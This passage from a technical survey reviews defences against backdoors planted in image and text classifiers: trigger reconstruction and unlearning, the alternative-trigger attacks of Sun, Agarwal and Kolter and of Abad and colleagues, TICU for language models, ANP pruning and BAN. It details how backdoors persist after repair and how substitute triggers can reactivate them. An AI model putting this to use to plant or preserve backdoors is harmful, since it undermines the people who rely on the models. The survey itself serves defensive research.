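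No fixed pattern can exactly reproduce WaNet's trigger, because WaNet warps the image. Warping moves pixels, so it leaves a plain grey image unchanged but shifts the edges in a striped one. A fixed pattern can't exactly reproduce Input-Aware's trigger either.

The range of triggers that a search can represent poorly predicts whether the repair will work. Using a single added pattern, I-BAU removed most of the effect of WaNet and Input-Aware, although neither attack adds a single pattern, and it failed on SIG and Narcissus, which do.

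### Why an inexact trigger often works

Unlearning with a reconstructed trigger can still remove the backdoor when that trigger differs from the true one. This is partly because, as Qiao and colleagues found, a range of patterns around the original trigger also work, and a search can find one that uses the same internal shortcut. Success depends on how similarly the network processes the two patterns, which may look quite different to a person.

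A much simplified network makes this more precise. Suppose one neuron detects the trigger, and its response is the dot product of its weights *w* with the features from the layer below. The true trigger adds a vector *d* to those features, and the reconstructed one adds *r*. Both have length 1, and the neuron is tuned to the true trigger, so *w* = *d*. The smallest change that stops the neuron responding to the reconstruction is

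*w* ← *w* − (*w*·*r*)*r*

The response to the true trigger then falls from 1 to 1 − *c*², where *c* = *d*·*r* is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It falls to 0.19 if *c* is 0.9, but only to 0.75 if *c* is 0.5. The reconstructed trigger has no effect after the repair in either case, so the defender could not distinguish the two cases by testing with it.

Partly reducing the response to the true trigger can also be enough to stop the attack, because the network predicts the target class only if that class scores higher than the true class. However, a partial reduction can leave a backdoor that a stronger version of the trigger would reactivate.

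*Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work for the claim that, if the defender knows the target class, unlearning brings ASR below 30% even with randomly generated images as triggers. A random image should have little in common with the true trigger, so the example above can't explain this. The earlier work probably got this result because it used gradient ascent, which lowers the target class's score on whatever images the defender supplies. That could weaken the backdoor even if none of those images resembles the trigger. But an ASR a little under 30% still leaves the attacker with a usable backdoor, and finding the target class is often the hard part.

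Gradient ascent also seems more sensitive to a poor reconstruction. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tests it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With the true trigger, gradient ascent could remove the backdoor, but the result depended heavily on when training stopped. With triggers reconstructed by DECREE, it often went too far, removing the backdoor but also substantially lowering clean accuracy. TBAR, the paper's own method, did better than gradient ascent on three of the attacks with the same reconstructed triggers.

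### Natural features in place of the trigger

Despite the random-image result, Sun, Zhang and colleagues worry about imprecise reconstruction when a trigger overlaps the features a model uses for ordinary recognition. When they ran Neural Cleanse on a face-recognition model, it tended to produce the target person's face instead of the trigger. The method searches for a pattern that makes the model predict that person, and the person's face does this too.

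The CASSOCK attack lays its trigger over the features that identify the person, and the HCB attack relies on an innocuous feature that many people share, in this case a smile. For both attacks, Neural Cleanse's reconstructed triggers reached the target class on 99% of images without matching the true trigger. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that the search has found the true trigger.

Their own method, IsTr, trains a generator to produce a pattern that makes an image look more like its own class, then subtracts that pattern. Subtracting it pushes the image away from its class without pulling it towards the features of any other, so the defender doesn't have to search each class in turn. To narrow the search, IsTr measures how much each part of the image affects the suspect model and compares this with a second model trained only on the clean set. It discards the largest differences,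 assumed to come from ordinary features, and the smallest, assumed to be noise, and uses the middle range as a mask for the trigger search. After unlearning, ASR was 0.22% for CASSOCK and 1.78% for HCB.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues also argue that more precise reconstructions give better repairs. They measured the average pixel difference between each reconstructed trigger and the true one:

| Dataset and attack | Average pixel difference | ASR after repair (%) |
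|---|---|---|
| Digits, two triggers | 0.0026 | 0.04 |
| Digits, BadNets | 0.0052 | 0.10 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets | 0.0224 | 0.13 |
| Faces, CASSOCK | 0.0708 | 0.22 |
| Digits, sine wave | 0.2290 | 2.17 |
| Traffic signs, sine wave | 0.2897 | 2.60 |

The two columns rise in the same order, but the table compares different attacks on different models. The two worst results both come from a sine wave that covers the whole image, which may be harder to unlearn for other reasons. A fairer test would repair the same model twice, once with a good reconstruction of the trigger and once with a bad one, but the paper doesn't include this test. The last row could support the opposite conclusion, since a reconstruction that was off by 0.29 per pixel still cut ASR from 100% to 2.60%.

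Natural features also cause false alarms. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues ran IsTr on models with no planted backdoor, it found patterns that sent 81.42% of digits, 73.66% of traffic signs and 90.48% of faces to a single class. They call these natural backdoors, and unlearning them brought all three rates below 0.3%. That may be a useful repair, but because clean models can contain such patterns too, finding one doesn't prove that a model was attacked.

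Another response is to remove the target class's natural features before searching for the trigger. *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025), a survey of machine unlearning, describes a method called UMA that first makes the model unlearn these features, so that a search for patterns that still make the model predict that class is more likely to find the backdoor.

### Alternative triggers

Even a perfect reconstruction might not be enough if other patterns activate the same backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, showed that someone with no knowledge of the trigger can find such patterns. They put a denoiser in front of the poisoned classifier and had the classifier vote over many noisy copies of each image. This makes it harder to fool, so adversarial examples need larger and more recognisable changes. On poisoned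 models, these changes often included blobs of colour related to the trigger. A person then cut out a blob, or made a plain patch in its colour, and stamped it on other images.

These patches often worked better than the attacker's trigger. On a five-class ImageNet model with a BadNets backdoor, the best patch succeeded on 89.2% of images, compared with 72.6% for the trigger and 43.6% for triggers generated by MESA. The method also worked when the trigger was a black and white pattern chosen to blend in with pictures of pandas. Two patches that looked nothing like that pattern succeeded 88.6% and 83.0% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the pattern itself.

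Sun, Agarwal and Kolter also checked that the patches depended on the poisoning. In a small study, people with no experience of backdoors used the method on a mixture of poisoned and clean models. Their patches worked 97% of the time on the poisoned models and 6% on the clean ones. The method is limited to patch triggers, and the researchers did not test it on repaired models.

Abad and colleagues did test repaired models. They started by estimating a backdoor direction in the network's features. If φ(*x*) is the feature vector just before the final layer, μ₀ is its average over clean images, and μ₁ is its average over the same images with the true trigger, the direction is

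*d* = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

To check that this direction matters, they moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along *d* by increasing amounts. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to 90% at 60% of the distance to the triggered features, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

The final layer suggests why other inputs could have the same effect. It computes the target class's score from a weight vector *w*ₜ, which splits into a part along *d* and a part *u* at right angles to it:

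*w*ₜ = *u* + *v*·*d*

If an input change shifts the features by *s*, the target's score rises by *u*·*s* + *v*(*d*·*s*). Abad and colleagues found that *v* is large, so any change that moves the features along *d* pushes the prediction toward the target class. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and the feature vector only 512, so many different input changes produce nearly the same shift.

Their feature-guided attack, FGA, searches for such changes. For each image, it maximises

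−ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*ₜ) + β⟨φ(*x*), *d*⟩

while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance ε of its original value. The first term makes the model predict the target class *y*ₜ. The second moves the features along the backdoor direction, with β setting its weight. The search takes 200 small gradient steps, and the result is a separate perturbation for each image.

Abad and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 models with BAN, which fine-tunes the model while perturbing its neurons, and with neural attention distillation (NAD). In this experiment, NAD's teacher was trained on the full unpoisoned dataset, which gave NAD a large advantage that real defenders wouldn't have. All figures are success rates in percent.

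| Attack | FGA before repair | True trigger after BAN | FGA after BAN | True trigger after NAD | FGA after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.78 | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Blend | 99.53 | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 100 | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-Aware | 92.36 | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

The true triggers mostly fell to about chance, while FGA still succeeded on 74–87% of images after BAN and 63–85% after NAD.

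Abad and colleagues then tried unlearning the true trigger itself, using triggered images with correct labels. This brought the true trigger's ASR close to chance, except for the Input-Aware attack. Perturbations that FGA had found before the repair often still worked, and a new search on the repaired model again found strong perturbations.

Finally, they unlearned FGA's own perturbations instead of the true trigger. Across two networks and four attacks on CIFAR-10, the perturbations still succeeded more than 95% of the time in six of the eight cases. They conclude that defences remove the trigger but leave the backdoor.

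### Whether the perturbations use the backdoor

That conclusion needs evidence that FGA succeeds because of the backdoor. Classifiers without backdoors are also vulnerable to perturbations computed for each image, and the perturbations here can be large. The main text gives a limit of 32/255 per pixel, about an eighth of the full range, but the appendix gives 8/255 as the default, so it isn't clear which limit applied to the tests after BAN and NAD.

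One control is to run the same search on a model that was never poisoned. Abad and colleagues trained clean models but tested them only with the attackers' original triggers, which succeeded at about the rate of chance. They don't report results for FGA or a plain targeted attack on those models. If either attack reached the same class on 80% of images in a clean model, the results after BAN would be weak evidence that a backdoor survived.

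Other results in the paper make this gap serious. A plain targeted attack, which aims for the target class and ignores the backdoor direction, matched or beat FGA in all twelve ResNet-18 comparisons at the 32/255 limit. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, it succeeded 99.89% of the time, compared with 99.78% for FGA. Abad and colleagues take this to mean that both methods reach the same backdoor region. It could equally mean that the target class is easy to reach in many directions, and that following the backdoor direction adds nothing.

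FGA's perturbations do align more closely with *d* than those of the plain attack, but FGA maximises that alignment, so this doesn't show that the attack needed it. Abad and colleagues' definition of the backdoor region doesn't help either, because it includes all features that the final layer assigns to the target class, even those of real airplanes and of any adversarial example that the model mistakes for one.

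Their theoretical argument has a similar weakness. In the abstract, they claim to prove that alternative triggers are inevitable, but they take the large value of *v* from measurements and assume that *u*·*s* is small. Little of the argument is specific to backdoors, since a clean model also has a weight vector for every class, and many input changes will move the features along that vector.

The failure to unlearn FGA's perturbations may also be because Abad and colleagues generated them only once. They trained on that one set for five passes and then attacked again, whereas BTI-DBF, SAU and I-BAU search again after updating the model. The training hardly changed how vulnerable the model was. At the 8/255 limit, a plain targeted attack had succeeded on 98.18% of images against the original BadNets model, and FGA succeeded on 97.24% after the unlearning. Input-Aware on ResNet-18 may not be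 a real exception, because although its ASR after unlearning was 17.76%, the plain attack had reached only 22.34% before it.

Some evidence suggests that the backdoor isn't the easiest weakness to exploit. When Abad and colleagues ran an untargeted attack on their WaNet model, only 1.03% of images ended up in the backdoor's target class. Mu and colleagues had found at least 40% in theirs. The backdoor may therefore affect nearby adversarial examples strongly in some models and hardly at all in others.

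A perturbation computed for each image is also much less convenient for an attacker than a trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter's patches are reusable and rarely work on clean models, so they are better evidence that alternative triggers exist. Neither paper provides a reusable alternative trigger that works on a repaired model but fails on a clean model given the same treatment. Abad and colleagues name a single perturbation that works across inputs and models as a goal for future work.

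### Training against a distribution of triggers

One answer to an uncertain trigger is to train against many versions of it, as MESA does for image patches. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, apply the idea to text classifiers. Their method, TICU, makes a pair from each clean sentence *x* by inserting a trigger drawn from a distribution, which gives *x*′. It then fine-tunes the model to treat the two alike, by minimising

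ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*) + KL(*p* ‖ *p*′) + KL(*p*′ ‖ *p*) + 0.1·(1 − cos(*h*, *h*′)) + 0.05·‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here *p* and *p*′ are the class probabilities for the two sentences, *h* and *h*′ are their internal representations, and θ₀ is the backdoored model's weights. The first term preserves ordinary accuracy, the next three reduce the trigger's effect, and the last keeps the weights close to θ₀.

Gradient ascent can move triggered inputs to another wrong class, whereas TICU penalises any change in the prediction. Pinsker's inequality bounds this change in terms of the penalty. If the divergence KL(*p* ‖ *p*′) for a pair is at most ε, no class's probability can differ by more than √(ε/2). For example, a divergence of 0.02 allows a change of at most 10 percentage points.

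Chapagain and colleagues tested five language models on three datasets with three attacks. They measured the gap between each method's accuracy on triggered text and that of a model retrained on clean data. TICU's gap was smaller than the best competing method's in 30 of the 45 combinations. With Llama 2 on film reviews and HiddenKiller, an attack whose trigger is a rare sentence structure, the gap was 0.36 points for TICU and 12.10 for the best competitor. But the competitor's gap varied greatly between its three runs, and the competitor left fewer sentences in the attacker's class, 5.96% compared with TICU's 19.96%. TICU's worst result was also on HiddenKiller, with Mistral on news articles, where 69.07% of triggered texts from other classes still received the attacker's label.

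TICU requires the defender to know more than the methods for images do. It estimates the trigger distribution from poisoned training examples, so the defender needs the poisoned data as well as the model. A separate tool, CUBE, finds these examples by looking for small, tight clusters. The defender also has to decide what form the trigger takes, since TICU extracts frequent words for one attack, a four-word phrase for another and a sentence template for the third. Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure how accurately CUBE found the poisoned examples, or how much better TICU would do with the true trigger.

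They also say that their bound covers only triggers from the estimated distribution. Sampling from a distribution helps when the true trigger is a variation on the one the defender has found, but it gives no assurance against a different kind of trigger, such as a change of sentence structure when the defender has trained the model to ignore particular words.

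## Adversarial neuron perturbation and pruning (ANP)

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) avoids the problem of inexact triggers because the defender never searches for a trigger. The defender perturbs the network rather than the clean images, then removes neurons that are sensitive to the perturbation and unnecessary for ordinary recognition. Wu and Wang based the method on an observation about how backdoored networks fail.

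### How backdoored models fail

A neuron multiplies the outputs *a* of the previous layer by its weights *w*, adds a bias *b*, and passes the sum through an activation function σ. An adversarial neuron perturbation rescales the weights and the bias separately:

σ((1 + δ)·*w*·*a* + (1 + ξ)·*b*)

Each neuron has its own δ and ξ, whose magnitudes can't exceed a budget ε. With ε = 0.4, a neuron's weights can all grow or shrink together by up to 40%, and its bias can change separately by up to 40%. The defender searches for the values that most increase the average loss on clean images. As in I-BAU, the same perturbation applies to every image.

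Wu and Wang ran this search for 300 gradient steps on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10: one clean, one with a BadNets backdoor and one with an Input-Aware backdoor. Both backdoors had airplane as the target class. Larger budgets caused more errors in all three networks, but the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one at the same budget. The backdoored networks mostly misclassified images as airplane, while the clean network's errors tended towards a class such as cat. None of the images had a trigger, and the search didn't favour any class.

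The BadNets attacker relabels 5% of the images in the other nine classes as "airplane", so the network trains on 7,250 images labelled "airplane" and 4,750 of each other class. The network might therefore favour "airplane" when perturbed because it is the most common label. To check, Wu and Wang trained a clean network on equally unbalanced data, with real airplane images in place of the mislabelled ones. Its error rate was close to that of the ordinary clean network, and it predicted "airplane" much less often than the BadNets network. A network with a SIG backdoor, which leaves the classes balanced, also made mostly target-class errors.

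These tests cover only one architecture and one dataset, but *BAN* later used the same effect to detect backdoors. Mu and colleagues found a similar effect in input space, where untargeted changes to images often made a backdoored model predict its target class.

### A worked example with one neuron

Suppose a neuron detects the trigger and is silent on clean images. On a photograph of a frog, its weighted input *w*·*a* is 0.5 and its bias is −0.6. The activation function is a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron outputs max(0, −0.1) = 0. With ε = 0.4, the search can enlarge the weights by 40% and shrink the bias by 40%:

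1.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.34

The neuron is now active without a trigger. Suppose ten neurons behave this way, and each adds twice its output to the "airplane" score. Together they add 10 × 2 × 0.34 = 6.8. If the frog photograph originally scored 5 for "frog" and 1 for "airplane", and the "frog" score stays the same, the "airplane" score rises to 7.8 and the network classifies the photograph as an airplane.

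The trigger activates the same neurons by raising their weighted input. If it raises the input to 2, each neuron outputs 1.4, and the ten add 28 to the airplane score. Pruning prevents both kinds of activation by setting a neuron's weights to zero and keeping its bias, so each of these neurons outputs max(0, −0.6) = 0 for any image.

The example also shows when the search can miss a backdoor neuron. This neuron becomes active only if ε is above about 0.09, and a neuron further from its activation point needs a larger budget. Wu and Wang note that shrinking a negative weighted input or bias raises a neuron's output, but a ReLU outputs zero until their sum is positive. If both are negative, scaling them by positive factors can't make the sum positive, so the neuron can become active only if perturbations in earlier layers change its input.

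### The mask objective

Sensitivity alone is a poor reason to delete a neuron, because disturbing a neuron that recognises frogs also causes errors. ANP therefore also measures how much the network needs each neuron on clean images. Every neuron gets a mask *m* between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and the defender chooses the masks that minimise

α·*L*(*m*·*w*, *b*) + (1 − α)·max *L*((*m* + δ)·*w*, (1 + ξ)·*b*)

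*L* is the average loss on the clean set, and the maximum is over all δ and ξ within the budget. The first term is the ordinary loss of the masked network, and the second is its loss under the worst perturbation. The coefficient α balances the two terms. At its usual value of 0.2, the perturbed loss has four times the weight of the ordinary loss.

Lowering the mask of a neuron that recognises frogs raises the first term, which pushes the mask back up. A silent backdoor neuron contributes nothing to the first term, so only the second term affects its mask. In the worked example, lowering the mask from 1 to 0.6 reduces the neuron's worst-case output from 0.34 to 0.14, and lowering it to 0.32 reduces the output to zero. The frog photograph then stops pushing the mask down, but images that give the neuron a larger weighted input can still lower it further.

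The masks never scale the biases. Wu and Wang keep a pruned neuron's bias to avoid losing more accuracy. The neuron then outputs a constant, which the defender can fold into the next layer's biases to make the network smaller.

### The algorithm step by step

Choosing directly which neurons to keep would mean comparing an impossible number of combinations. ANP lets the masks take any value between 0 and 1 during optimisation and rounds them at the end:

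1. Set every mask to 1, so that the network starts out unpruned.
2. Take a batch of clean images, 128 in the main experiments.
3. Choose a random δ and ξ for each neuron, between −ε and ε.
4. Move each δ and ξ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Take a gradient step on the masks to lower the objective, then clip them to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, 2,000 times in the main experiments.
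7. Prune every neuron whose mask is no higher than a threshold, usually 0.2, and set the other masks back to 1.

The random start matters because an inactive ReLU neuron passes back no gradient. If δ and ξ started at zero, the frog photograph would produce no gradient for the neuron in the worked example. With ε = 0.4, about 30% of random starts make that neuron active, and step 4 can then increase its output further.

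A single step often stops short of the limit. If δ starts at −0.3, adding 0.4 brings it only to 0.1. For a neuron whose loss rises with δ, a single step brings δ to 75% of the limit on average. More steps would find a stronger perturbation, but this does not always help.

The preprint of Wu and Wang's paper has a misprint in line 9 of the algorithm, which clips δ instead of ξ. The conference version is correct. Code that follows the preprint literally would overwrite each bias perturbation with the weight perturbation. In the worked example, the weighted input and the bias would then both grow in magnitude by 40%, giving 0.7 − 0.84 = −0.14, and the neuron would stay inactive.

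Each mask update needs one extra backward pass, while ordinary adversarial training commonly needs ten. ANP took an average of 241.5 seconds to repair a ResNet-18, compared with 93.8 for fine-tuning and 1,427.1 for fine-pruning.

### Batch normalisation

ResNet-18 and many other image networks use batch normalisation (BatchNorm), which would cancel these perturbations. BatchNorm takes a neuron's weighted sums over a batch of images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β.

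Suppose a neuron's sums for three images are 1, 2 and 3. BatchNorm turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22 before applying γ and β. Increasing the weights by 40% changes the sums to 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2, but BatchNorm still turns them into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Changing the bias has no effect either, because subtracting the mean removes any constant.

Wu and Wang therefore perturb γ and β, which are applied after the normalisation, and apply the mask to γ. The worked example still holds if 0.5 is the normalised input multiplied by γ and −0.6 is β.

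### Why masks need little data

A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, since each channel of a convolutional layer counts as one neuron. With 500 clean images, fine-tuning adjusts about 22,000 weights per image, while ANP adjusts about ten masks per image. Wu and Wang say this difference is why ANP works with so little data.

Also, a mask can only weaken features the network already has, whereas fine-tuning can overwrite useful features with ones that fit only the 500 images. ANP can still delete a useful neuron by mistake, and with 50 images it kept ASR below 6% but lost more accuracy.

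### Results with 500 clean images

For the main tests, Wu and Wang trained ResNet-18 networks on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and took the defender's 500 images from the rest. They used ε = 0.4, α = 0.2 and a threshold of 0.2 for every attack. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after ANP | ASR before | ASR after ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
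| BadNets | 93.73 | 90.20 | 99.97 | 0.45 |
| Blend | 94.82 | 93.44 | 100.0 | 0.46 |
| Input-Aware, one target | 93.89 | 92.62 | 98.49 | 0.88 |
| Input-Aware, all-to-all | 94.10 | 92.79 | 92.88 | 0.86 |
| CLB | 93.78 | 92.67 | 99.94 | 3.98 |
| SIG | 93.64 | 93.40 | 94.26 | 0.28 |

ANP used the same settings against a fixed patch, a full-image pattern and triggers that differ for each image. It also removed the all-to-all backdoor, since the search needs no target class. Its largest accuracy loss was 3.5 points, on BadNets, where fine-pruning lost only 1.6. These results were measured immediately after pruning, before any further training that might revive a backdoor.

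The next table compares the average changes for all the methods in these tests. Mode connectivity repair searches for a better model along a curve in weight space between two backdoored models.

| Method | Average fall in ASR, in points | Average fall in clean accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 85.24 | 3.53 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 94.55 | 7.04 |
| Fine-pruning | 76.33 | 2.00 |
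| Mode connectivity repair | 81.26 | 7.70 |
| ANP | 96.44 | 1.47 |

ANP's main advantage over the stronger fine-tuning is that it preserves more accuracy. Most of the difference in ASR comes from Blend, where average ASR after fine-tuning was 10.20%, with a standard deviation of 20.64 points across the five runs. On the other five attacks, average ASR was 1.6% after fine-tuning and 1.3% after ANP, but fine-tuning reduced accuracy far more.

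ANP beat fine-pruning on average in both respects. Unlike fine-pruning, ANP learns which neurons to remove and can prune any layer, not just the last convolutional one, and the choice of layer can matter. In a small digit classifier, pruning two convolutional neurons removed the backdoor.

### What the perturbation adds

To test whether the perturbation is necessary, Wu and Wang set α to 1, which leaves only the ordinary loss. On a BadNets model, ASR then stayed high throughout the optimisation, and no mask came close to zero. With the perturbation, ASR fell and a distinct group of masks reached zero.

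Pruning the neurons with the lowest masks reduced ASR once the defender had removed more than 5% of neurons, whether or not the optimisation had used the perturbation. But without the perturbation, clean accuracy also began to fall sharply at that point. Optimising the ordinary loss alone gives low masks to backdoor neurons, but also to some neurons needed for clean accuracy, and adding the perturbation separates the two groups.

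The separation starts early. After 20 iterations, pruning the 4% of neurons with the lowest masks reduced ASR to 6.28%, though clean accuracy was only 86.65%. ASR rose again when more than 10% of neurons were pruned, which Wu and Wang attribute to incomplete separation. This rise did not occur with 100 or more iterations, and 100 iterations worked about as well as 2,000 when the defender pruned less than 8% of neurons.

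After a longer training run of 2,000 iterations, the defender had to prune about one percentage point more of the neurons to remove the backdoor. Wu and Wang suspect that some sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor get low mask values late in the optimisation. Clean networks also have sensitive neurons, so a low mask value doesn't prove that a neuron belongs to a backdoor.

### Why a stronger search can do worse

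In a minimax problem such as I-BAU's, a better inner search usually gives the outer step better information. In ANP, a stronger search helped with a small budget but did harm with a large one. Wu and Wang varied the number of search steps against Blend, using 500 clean images:

| Budget ε | Search steps | Neurons pruned | ASR after repair (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.19 | 93.62 |
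| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 13.40 | 93.07 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 1.06 | 92.95 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.90 | 92.72 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.46 | 93.44 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 239 | 1.30 | 94.07 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.30 | 93.57 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.34 | 94.28 |

With a perturbation budget of ε = 0.1, one step is too weak to distinguish the backdoor neurons from the rest, and extra steps find more of them. Wu and Wang argue that with ε = 0.4, extra steps make too many neurons look suspicious for ANP to pick out the backdoor ones. They recommend one step with the larger budget, which also takes about a quarter as long as ten steps.

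A defender who can't measure ASR and picks the run with the highest clean accuracy would, at each budget in the table, also pick the one with the highest ASR. The ten-step run with ε = 0.4 would look like the best of all eight, because it kept the most accuracy and pruned the most neurons, but the trigger still worked on almost a third of images. That run seems to have deleted many neurons that were not needed for either ordinary recognition or the backdoor.

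### Budgets, thresholds and network types

Other changes to the settings made less difference. On BadNets with ε = 0.4, ASR stayed below 4% for every α up to 0.6, and clean accuracy was at least 90% for every α of 0.1 or more. With α fixed at 0.2, a budget of ε = 0.2 left an ASR of 7.45%, while very large budgets reduced accuracy because the optimisation converged poorly. Wu and Wang describe ANP as stable for budgets between 0.2 and 0.7 and conclude that it isn't sensitive to its settings.

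That conclusion holds better within one dataset than across several. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) compares ANP with other defences using different settings for each dataset:

| Dataset | Budget ε | α | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| German traffic signs | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.001 |

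The threshold for traffic signs is 400 times the one for Tiny ImageNet, so a defender with a new dataset can't safely assume that 0.2 will work.

Wu and Wang compared two pruning rules on BadNets versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones. One rule removes a fixed fraction of neurons, starting with those that have the lowest mask values, and the other removes every neuron whose mask value is below a fixed threshold. No single fraction suited all four networks. ResNet-18 lost its backdoor only after 5% of its neurons were pruned, but MobileNet-V2 lost a lot of accuracy beyond that point. ANP uses a threshold because any value between 0.2 and 0.5 worked for all four networks.

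Wu and Wang also used a smaller perturbation budget for MobileNet-V2, ε = 0.2, because the optimisation failed to converge at ε = 0.4. A defender could notice this failure from the loss on clean images, without knowing the trigger. A budget that is too small is harder to notice, because the optimisation converges and the model keeps its accuracy while the backdoor survives.

### Choosing settings without the trigger

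Wu and Wang suggest that the defender plant a known backdoor, such as BadNets, in a model, tune ANP against it, and use the same settings on the suspect model. This is reasonable if different attacks respond similarly to the same settings. ASR stayed low for BadNets, Blend and CLB until α passed about 0.5, which supports this. But the defender needs a comparable model for this tuning, and 500 images are too few to train one from scratch.

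Benchmarks can hide the difficulty of choosing a pruning threshold. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) notes that BackdoorBench tries many thresholds for ANP and, among those that lose less than 10% of the original accuracy, keeps the one with the lowest ASR on the test set. A real defender can't measure ASR without the trigger. *TARE* compares this selection with a rule that doesn't need the trigger and prunes as much as the same accuracy limit allows.

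They also applied ANP to clean counterparts of the backdoored models, trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor. The table shows how much accuracy these clean models lost. A backdoor counts as removed if its ASR is 5% or less.

| Attack | Accuracy lost by clean models, benchmark's rule (points) | Accuracy lost by clean models, blind rule (points) | Backdoors removed by either rule |
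|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.49 | 6.44 | 11 of 11 |
| WaNet | 1.78 | 6.79 | 8 of 8 |
| Blend | 3.86 | 5.95 | 6 of 8 |
| Refool | 4.72 | 6.18 | 5 of 5 |
| BppAttack | 4.28 | 6.55 | 5 of 5 |

The blind rule removed as many backdoors as the benchmark's rule. The two rules chose the same threshold in 97 of 110 runs on backdoored models, so knowing the ASR rarely changed the repair. They agreed in only 35 of 110 runs on the clean counterparts. With no working backdoor, differences in ASR between thresholds are mostly noise, and the lowest ASR often came from a threshold that barely pruned the model. The benchmark's rule therefore makes ANP look less damaging to clean models than it would be in practice.

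The blind rule also depends on how much accuracy the defender is willing to lose. Using their own version of ANP and a two-point limit on accuracy loss, Xu, Xu and Zhu removed the backdoor from only 3 of 14 BadNets models, and the average ASR was 51%. The networks and poisoning rates differed from those in the benchmark, so the tighter limit may not fully explain the result. But a two-point limit would also have ruled out Wu and Wang's BadNets repair with 500 images, which lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

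Errors in the code can also go unnoticed. Xu, Xu and Zhu first applied α to the perturbed loss instead of the ordinary one, so setting α to 0.2 had the same effect as setting it to 0.8 in the correct code, well outside the range that worked for Wu and Wang. They also drew the random perturbation only once instead of every round, and they masked the BatchNorm shift as well as the scale, so pruned neurons lost their biases. Fixing these errors and the pruning rule stopped ANP from ruining some of the clean models, but this corrected version was the one that left the backdoor in 11 of the 14 poisoned models.

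## Other methods that mask, prune or retrain suspect neurons

ANP perturbs neurons to find suspect ones, then deletes those. Later methods identify backdoor neurons by other signs, or retrain the network instead of deleting parts of it.

### BAN: perturb the neurons, then retrain

BAN uses ANP's neuron perturbations to detect backdoors and to guide fine-tuning. To test a model, the defender searches for the δ and ξ that most increase the loss on clean images, using 30 gradient steps and a budget of 0.3 on CIFAR-10. A backdoored model should then assign many clean images to the target class. This effect varied widely between searches, so BAN also learns a feature mask *m*, using BTI-DBF's mask objective plus a term, λ·‖*m*‖₁, that penalises large masks. The defender then classifies clean images with the perturbed network, using only the features that the mask excludes, and flags the model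 if the predictions concentrate in one class.

Without the penalty, the mask for a BadNets model added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192, labelling nearly every feature as benign; with it, the total was 2,259. Adding the penalty to BTI-DBF raised the number of models detected from 5 to 18 out of 20 for BadNets, and from 0 to 20 for Blend. The mask still did not isolate the BadNets features well, because the model classified clean images almost as well with the rejected features (a loss of 0.26) as with the kept ones (0.21). For WaNet, the losses were 2.34 and 0.06. *BAN* therefore argues that feature masks alone favour backdoors with prominent features, and that neuron perturbation provides the evidence they miss.

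Across 360 CIFAR-10 models with three architectures, BAN correctly classified 97.2% as clean or backdoored, compared with 86.4% for the corrected BTI-DBF and 60.6% for Neural Cleanse. BAN flagged none of the 60 clean models, but Neural Cleanse was slightly better at detecting the Blend attack. BAN's penalty needs careful tuning. In one example, raising λ from 0.7 to 0.8 shrank the mask's total from 7,898 to 597. The defender can see this drop without knowing the trigger. BAN sets λ to 0.75.

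To repair a model, BAN trains the weights *w* and biases *b* to minimise

ℓ(*f*(*x*; *w*, *b*), *y*) + 0.5·ℓ(*f*(*x*; (1 + δ)·*w*, (1 + ξ)·*b*), *y*)

The second term requires correct answers even under the perturbation. In the earlier one-neuron example, the perturbation made a previously silent backdoor neuron output 0.34 on a frog photograph, so the neuron affected the loss and training could change its weights.

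The next table compares repairs of ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. Plain fine-tuning used BAN's settings without the second term, and both methods used 2,500 clean images. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after plain fine-tuning | ASR after BTI-DBF | ASR after BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41 | 87.81 | 13.12 | 1.97 |
| Blend | 100 | 99.99 | 100 | 4.10 |
| WaNet | 99.37 | 1.10 | 4.89 | 0.91 |
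| Input-Aware | 97.88 | 0.46 | 1.59 | 1.48 |
| BppAttack | 99.93 | 4.46 | 2.73 | 2.58 |
| Average clean accuracy | 93.80 | 93.40 | 90.71 | 92.43 |

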